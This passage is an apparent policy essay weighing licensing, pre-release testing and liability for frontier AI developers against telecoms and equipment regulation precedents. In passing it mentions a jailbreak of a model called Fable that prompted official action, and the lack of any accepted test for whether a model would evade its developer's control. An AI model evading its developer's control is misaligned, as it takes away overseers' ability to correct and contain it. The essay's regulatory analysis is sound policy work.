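Henry and colleagues rely on two assumptions that make late control look better than it would be for frontier AI. They assume that all test results are public, but a developer usually knows more than the regulator. They also assume that a bad product does harm steadily while it is on the market, but a cyberattack could do most of its damage in a day.

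Withdrawal also has costs. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines when a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen its decision, for activities that are costly to undo and whose effects on others become clearer only after they begin. For a hosted model, the costs of undoing a release include losses like those of Fable's customers.

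One objection to strict checks on published weights is that the same abilities will soon be available elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues report that about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. If a rival publishes similar weights within months, refusing one release only delays the danger.

But a delay can be useful if defenders know what is coming. Ball describes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026) how Anthropic gave partners including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft early access to Mythos so that they could repair weaknesses in important software. A few months' head start is valuable when the remedy is a software update, but less so against a biological weapon, because a new vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute.

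### Finding and checking a handful of developers

For public releases, the second premise is more plausible in AI than in telecoms. The European telecoms database held more than 65,000 entries in 2024, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier. Even if ten developers each released four models a year, a regulator would have only 40 releases to follow, and most would be widely reported.

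The premise behind the telecoms rule is much weaker when developers train models or use them internally, because the regulator may not know that a model exists. Telecoms companies that entered the market without notifying the regulator at least had customers who could complain.

Early checks are also more practical in AI because there are few developers. A telecoms regulator that examined every newcomer's business plan would have had too much to read, but an AI regulator with enough staff could read 40 files a year. Frontier developers can also cope with demands that would ruin a small phone company. *From Principles to Rules* assumes that they can bear some uncertainty about what the regulator wants, because there are only a handful of them and they have millions of customers.

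The regulator may lack staff who can understand the files. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities. Such a shortage would delay releases if the regulator checks models before they reach the market, and would leave models on the market unexamined if it checks them afterwards.

The number of relevant companies may also grow as training becomes cheaper. A regulator could keep the number small by raising the compute threshold each year, but would then leave some dangerous models unchecked.

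### What tests can show before release

A telecoms regulator cannot measure the quality of a network that does not exist yet, but a frontier model exists before its first customer arrives, so the developer and the regulator can test it before then. They can also check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, who can access the weights, and which safeguards are switched on. The third premise is therefore no reason to postpone these checks.

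The telecoms rule does apply to how a model behaves once it has millions of users. Anderljung and colleagues describe a user who found, years after GPT-3's release, that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Users also discovered that language models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step. The second discovery is more worrying for a regulator because it shows that a model can have abilities that its developer's tests missed.

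Tests before release are therefore much better at proving that a model has an ability than that it doesn't. Suppose one in ten new models can carry out a certain kind of attack, and a test detects the ability in 60% of the models that have it, with no false alarms. If the test finds the ability, the regulator knows the model is dangerous. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls only from 10% to about 4%.

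The test would stop 60% of the dangerous models before release, which no later check could do. Critics of licensing can fairly say that an official certificate would lead the public to mistake the 4% for zero. A regulator could make that mistake less likely by reporting that testers found no evidence of the ability, without declaring the model safe.

Smith would make licences depend on evaluations at regular intervals during training, before release and while customers use the model. Regulators could then use evidence from each stage, but they would still need to monitor models after market entry.

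### Safety and competition as aims

When governments opened their telephone markets, they wanted new companies to challenge the former monopolies. A long application form worked against that aim, even if every question on it was reasonable. Frontier AI regulation mainly aims to prevent severe harm, and a check that keeps out a developer that cannot protect its model weights serves that aim.

More competition can even make the problem worse. *From Principles to Rules* argues that market incentives lead developers to underinvest in safety, particularly if they believe the winner of the race will take the whole market. A newcomer that pushes established developers to cut prices may also lead them to shorten their tests.

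Still, a regulator cannot ignore competition. Anderljung and colleagues, who treat licensing as a serious option, warn that regulation can increase the power of established companies. They suggest subsidies and support to limit compliance costs for smaller organisations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also argue that concentration is itself a safety risk. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw can affect all of them at once.

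However, early checks can also encourage entry. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider companies that fear courts will make mistakes. Suppose a new company expects a profit of $50 million from a safe product, but there is a 10% chance that a court will wrongly order it to pay $600 million. It would expect to lose $10 million, so it would stay out of the market. If spending $5 million to meet a safety standard protected it from such claims, it would expect to earn $45 million and would enter.

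Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that complying with a standard should sometimes remove liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalties. This answer to the fourth premise depends on a good standard. If a developer could avoid all liability by passing a weak test, it would have little reason to look for dangers the test misses.

### Scarce frequencies and scarce chips

Telecoms law never completely abolished early checks, and its exceptions might suit AI better than its general rule. The best-known exception is for radio frequencies. *Europe's Liberalised Telecommunications Market*, the European Commission's 1999 guide to the rules, explains that a country could limit the number of mobile operators if the available band physically had no room for more, but not merely because officials thought the market would support only three. A country that set a limit had to publish its reasons,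 review the limit at reasonable intervals and invite applications under objective criteria.

Advanced AI chips are also scarce, and a developer that rents 100,000 of them leaves fewer for others. But manufacturers can increase the supply of chips, unlike the supply of radio frequencies. Two training runs in neighbouring data centres don't interfere with each other the way two transmitters on the same frequency would. Chips already have owners who can sell or rent them, so the state doesn't have to decide who gets them.

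An exception based on scarcity should end when the scarcity does, as happened with telephone numbers. Regulators used to treat numbers as scarce, but EU law required countries to make enough available from July 1997. After that, countries could no longer limit licences because of a shortage of numbers. Only "golden numbers", which are especially easy to remember, could still count as scarce. Likewise, a licence for AI developers that depended on a shortage of chips would lose its justification when supply caught up.

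The state also regulates frequencies to protect third parties, since a badly managed transmitter can interfere with the communications of people who have no contract with the operator. This reason is more relevant to frontier models than scarcity is, because a dangerous model can also harm people who have never used it. It is a good reason for regulation, but it doesn't depend on chips being scarce.

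The state would gain more from using compute to check developers than from rationing it. Smith sketches a system with three licences, using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need one for the data centre, OpenAI would need another to train a frontier model there, and a third would cover the model's release. A data centre is large, fixed in place and hard to hide, which would help regulators find internal models. Its licence could require protection against theft before any valuable model weights are stored there, but could not show whether a particular model will be dangerous.

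### Whether a model is more like a device or an operator

European law also once required prior approval for equipment such as telephones and modems. According to the European Commission, the rules in force in 1999 normally required a manufacturer to submit a specimen to an independent body for testing, or to have that body approve its quality system. A new directive, which applied in full from 8 April 2000, replaced this approval with the manufacturer's own declaration that the product met the legal requirements.

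| Equipment under the 1999 directive | What the manufacturer did before selling it | Did it have to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Connected to a fixed network | Prepared technical documents and declared compliance | No |
| Radio equipment covered by an accepted European standard | The same, plus specified radio tests | No |
| Radio equipment without such a standard | Ran tests chosen by an independent body and sent it the file | Up to four weeks for an opinion |

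In the last case the manufacturer could still sell the equipment after a negative opinion, at its own risk. Authorities relied instead on inspecting products already on sale and on the manufacturer's liability. They could also ban radio equipment likely to cause interference.

The Commission expected the change to bring products to market sooner and encourage innovation. It also said it could require less protection of the network because most networks had become self-protecting. If someone plugged in a faulty modem, the network would probably keep working.

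The EU later tightened the rule in its 2014 Radio Equipment Directive. A manufacturer can still assess its own product for interference if it follows an accepted standard. Otherwise, it generally needs an independent body to examine the design or approve its quality system before it can sell the product, and it can no longer ignore a negative result.

A set of model weights is like a device because it is a fixed object that experts can test before sale, every copy is the same, and it leaves the developer's control when a customer downloads it. A hosted model is more like an operator's service, because the developer runs it continuously, can change it overnight and can see how people use it. The developer also resembles an operator, since its security and management affect all its models. A regulator can therefore reasonably ask the same company for different information depending on whether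 it is checking the developer, a hosted service or a set of weights.

In telecoms, both categories ended up with light entry rules, but for devices this depended on accepted standards and networks with their own protections. Neither condition holds for the most dangerous uses of AI. There is no accepted test for whether a model would evade its developer's control, and hospitals and power companies still run software with known weaknesses. The equipment rules therefore support accepting a developer's own declaration for risks that have good tests, and requiring an outside examination before publication for risks that don't.

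An outside body can do useful work even when there is no standard to apply. According to *From Principles to Rules*, it is much easier to judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate than to prescribe adequate practices in advance. The file might contain a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough. An examiner could reject a safety case that left out theft of the model's weights, for instance, without having a complete theory of AI safety.

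### When liability is enough

The equipment rules relied on liability for any damage to make manufacturers careful. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four conditions that determine whether liability works better than regulation. The last column of the table applies them to frontier AI.

| Condition | When it favours liability | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
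| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the authority | They usually know more, but also miss dangers |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm it might cause | Yes for ordinary harm, no for a catastrophe |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify the company and sue | Often for hosted models, much less often for published or stolen weights |
| Administrative cost | Occasional lawsuits cost less than supervising everyone | Supervision is fairly cheap because there are few of them |

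Of the four conditions, knowledge favours liability, and the other three favour regulation, at least for the worst harms. Ability to pay probably matters most. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. It is worth $10 billion to society. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose at most $100 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments by at most $1 billion. If victims had only an even chance of suing successfully, the saving would be at most $500 million. Both savings are less than the safeguard's cost, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it.

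A law could require developers to insure themselves, but insurers are unlikely to cover a $1 trillion loss. A large fine after the disaster would not help either, since the company would already be bankrupt. Checks after entry can still work if they find a missing safeguard before it leads to harm. Weak liability is therefore a reason to regulate, but it is a reason to check before entry only when harm could follow too quickly for a later check to prevent it.

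Liability and regulation can also work together. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that the regulator knows too little about risk and that companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Under these assumptions, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk as much as it should, and using both is generally better. For AI, the regulator could require a minimum set of tests, while liability would give the developer a reason to act on dangers that only it knows about.

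Henry and colleagues recommend lenient approval and no liability for products that bring large benefits to people other than the company and its customers, because heavy liability discourages companies from testing and launching them. A developer could use this result to argue for quickly releasing a model that speeds up medical research. But Henry and colleagues treat liability as a steady charge for as long as a bad product stays on the market, so their result is a poor guide to a product that might cause a catastrophe in one day.

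### Security vetting of foreign-owned carriers

American telecoms law combines open entry with a strict early check for a small group of companies. Since 1999, a blanket authorisation has let domestic carriers offer services between states without applying. But to provide international service, a carrier must apply to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which generally refers the application to a security committee if foreigners own a substantial share of the carrier, usually at least 10%.

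The committee, known as Team Telecom, consists of the Attorney General and the secretaries of defence and homeland security. An executive order of April 2020 gave it a formal structure and time limits. The FCC then adopted standard questions that applicants must answer, covering:

- the company's structure and shareholders;
- its relationships with foreign entities;
- its finances;
- its record of complying with the law;
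- its planned services, operations and network.

The committee has 120 days for a first review and another 90 if it decides the risk needs a closer look. It can recommend that the FCC grant the application, refuse it, or grant it on conditions such as limits on who may access customer records. However, the 120 days begin only once the committee considers the applicant's answers complete, so the process can take much longer than 210 days. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied in 2011, before these deadlines existed, and the FCC refused its application in 2019.

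This exception is a better precedent for frontier AI than the scarcity of frequencies is, because it addresses harm that may be impossible to correct later. A carrier that helps a foreign government listen to calls may leave no trace, and no one can take back what the government learns. The theft of model weights creates much the same problem.

The questions also concern facts that exist before the company starts. An AI regulator could similarly ask about a developer's ownership, security and test environments before training, without having to predict what the model will be able to do. Such a review might have given officials a chance to notice the faults behind the incidents of 2026.

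The timetable would suit AI badly because a model that waited 210 days could be out of date on release. So a review of the developer would have to cover several training runs. The regulator could update the review when something important changed, such as the ownership or the location of the weights.

Team Telecom also shows that regulators may still need later checks after an early one. In October 2021, the FCC revoked the authorisation of China Telecom's American subsidiary, which had operated in the country for nearly 20 years, and gave it 60 days to stop its services there. Officials had learned little from the company's first approval about the risks they would see two decades later.

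### The case for a licence

Anderljung and colleagues treat licensing as an option only for the most dangerous AI activities. They would first want evidence that an activity could cause large-scale harm and a finding that other approaches are inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing might burden developers too much, given the risks of the models then available. They also wanted governments to invest in safety standards, evaluation methods and expert staff before requiring licences.

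Mythos has made the condition about harm easier to satisfy. It is less clear that the other conditions are met. The EU's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is hard to know whether reporting duties and later checks are inadequate. Regulators also still lack staff.

They would consider a licence for training as well as one for release. Some research that can itself harm outsiders already requires permission before it begins. American companies need a special certificate to fly experimental aircraft, and laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous germs and toxins.

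In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose treating high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer has justified it. The developer would have to show that the system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that it has a legitimate purpose and legal basis. This would shift the burden of proof to the company, much as European chemicals law does.

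The proposal works best when the system's use is known in advance. A developer can show how a system that ranks job applicants treats men and women, but cannot justify beforehand everything that customers might do with a general-purpose model. For frontier models, the duty to justify would have to be limited to a few defined dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Sexton (2026) makes the most direct recent case for a licence in *Check Before Launch*, written for the American think tank Third Way. He would make vetting mandatory for frontier models and prohibit the release of any that fail. His main argument is that the US government already decides which models reach the public, but without consistent rules. According to Sexton, officials acted against Fable after another company told them about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), without any systematic finding that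 Fable was riskier than comparable models.

Sexton proposes two ways to organise the vetting. The government's testing centre could decide on releases itself. This is simple and lets the centre use classified information, but it makes political interference easier. Or the government could license private verification organisations to check developers' claims. These organisations might be quicker and more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them, which could make them reluctant to object.

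The FRONTIER Act would use such verifiers, but Sexton points out that it does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. In ETO's terms, this is not an individual licence, because a developer may start unless somebody objects.

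Sexton's comparison with other products is less convincing. He lists cars among the products the United States vets before they reach the public, but American carmakers certify the crash safety of their own vehicles. The regulator buys some of them after they go on sale and tests whether they comply. This system is closer to the European rule for modems than to drug approval, and it works because detailed standards specify what the manufacturer has to test.

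### The case against a licence

Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects both nationalisation and a licence modelled on drug approval. He doubts a single body could cover all the risks of a general-purpose technology, and he expects the AI industry and groups that oppose AI to put pressure on such a body. He also thinks a licensing authority would have too much power over a technology the whole economy may come to depend on.

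Limiting the licence to a few severe dangers would largely answer the objection about scope. The objection about power is harder to answer, because officials could use even a narrow licence to delay a company they dislike for unrelated reasons. Sexton replies that they can already do this without a statute. A law with published criteria, deadlines and appeals would probably restrain them more than the informal arrangement of 2026 does, but it would also give every later government a lawful way to stop a release.

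Ball instead proposes more disclosure from developers about the most serious risks, funding for specialised government testing, and a network of private organisations that verify developers' safety claims. This is close to Sexton's second option. Both want someone outside the company to check its claims, but they disagree on whether a failed check should automatically block the release.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor treat licensing as part of a policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, which they think is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the model, such as better software security. They also argue that safety often depends on how people use a model. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for advertising or fraud, and the model writing it may lack the information to distinguish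 the two.

Their approach would make society able to withstand AI models, much as self-protecting telephone networks could withstand the equipment connected to them. If a hospital's systems could withstand an attack by any available model, regulators would have less reason to examine each model before release. The approach also best addresses the problem that refusing one developer market access does not stop the others.

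Telephone networks could protect themselves before the EU dropped prior approval, but many of the defences against AI misuse do not exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues also support such defences, including screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences by the companies that fill them, but as an addition to regulation. Until these defences are in place, a short check before a developer publishes a model's weights can give defenders time to prepare, and a regulator can relax the check as the defences improve.

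*From Principles to Rules* takes a position between the two camps. It proposes starting with broad duties, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level, while regulators and independent experts closely watch how developers fulfil them. Developers might have to submit a safety case before release. More specific rules would follow as good practice emerged and regulators gained experience.

This would avoid writing immature tests into law, but "acceptable" is a vague standard for refusing a release, and a developer could dispute the refusal for months. A refusal is easier to defend when the safety case is missing or the developer has not run a test it promised. A regulator could begin with these narrower grounds while it learns which test results predict harm.
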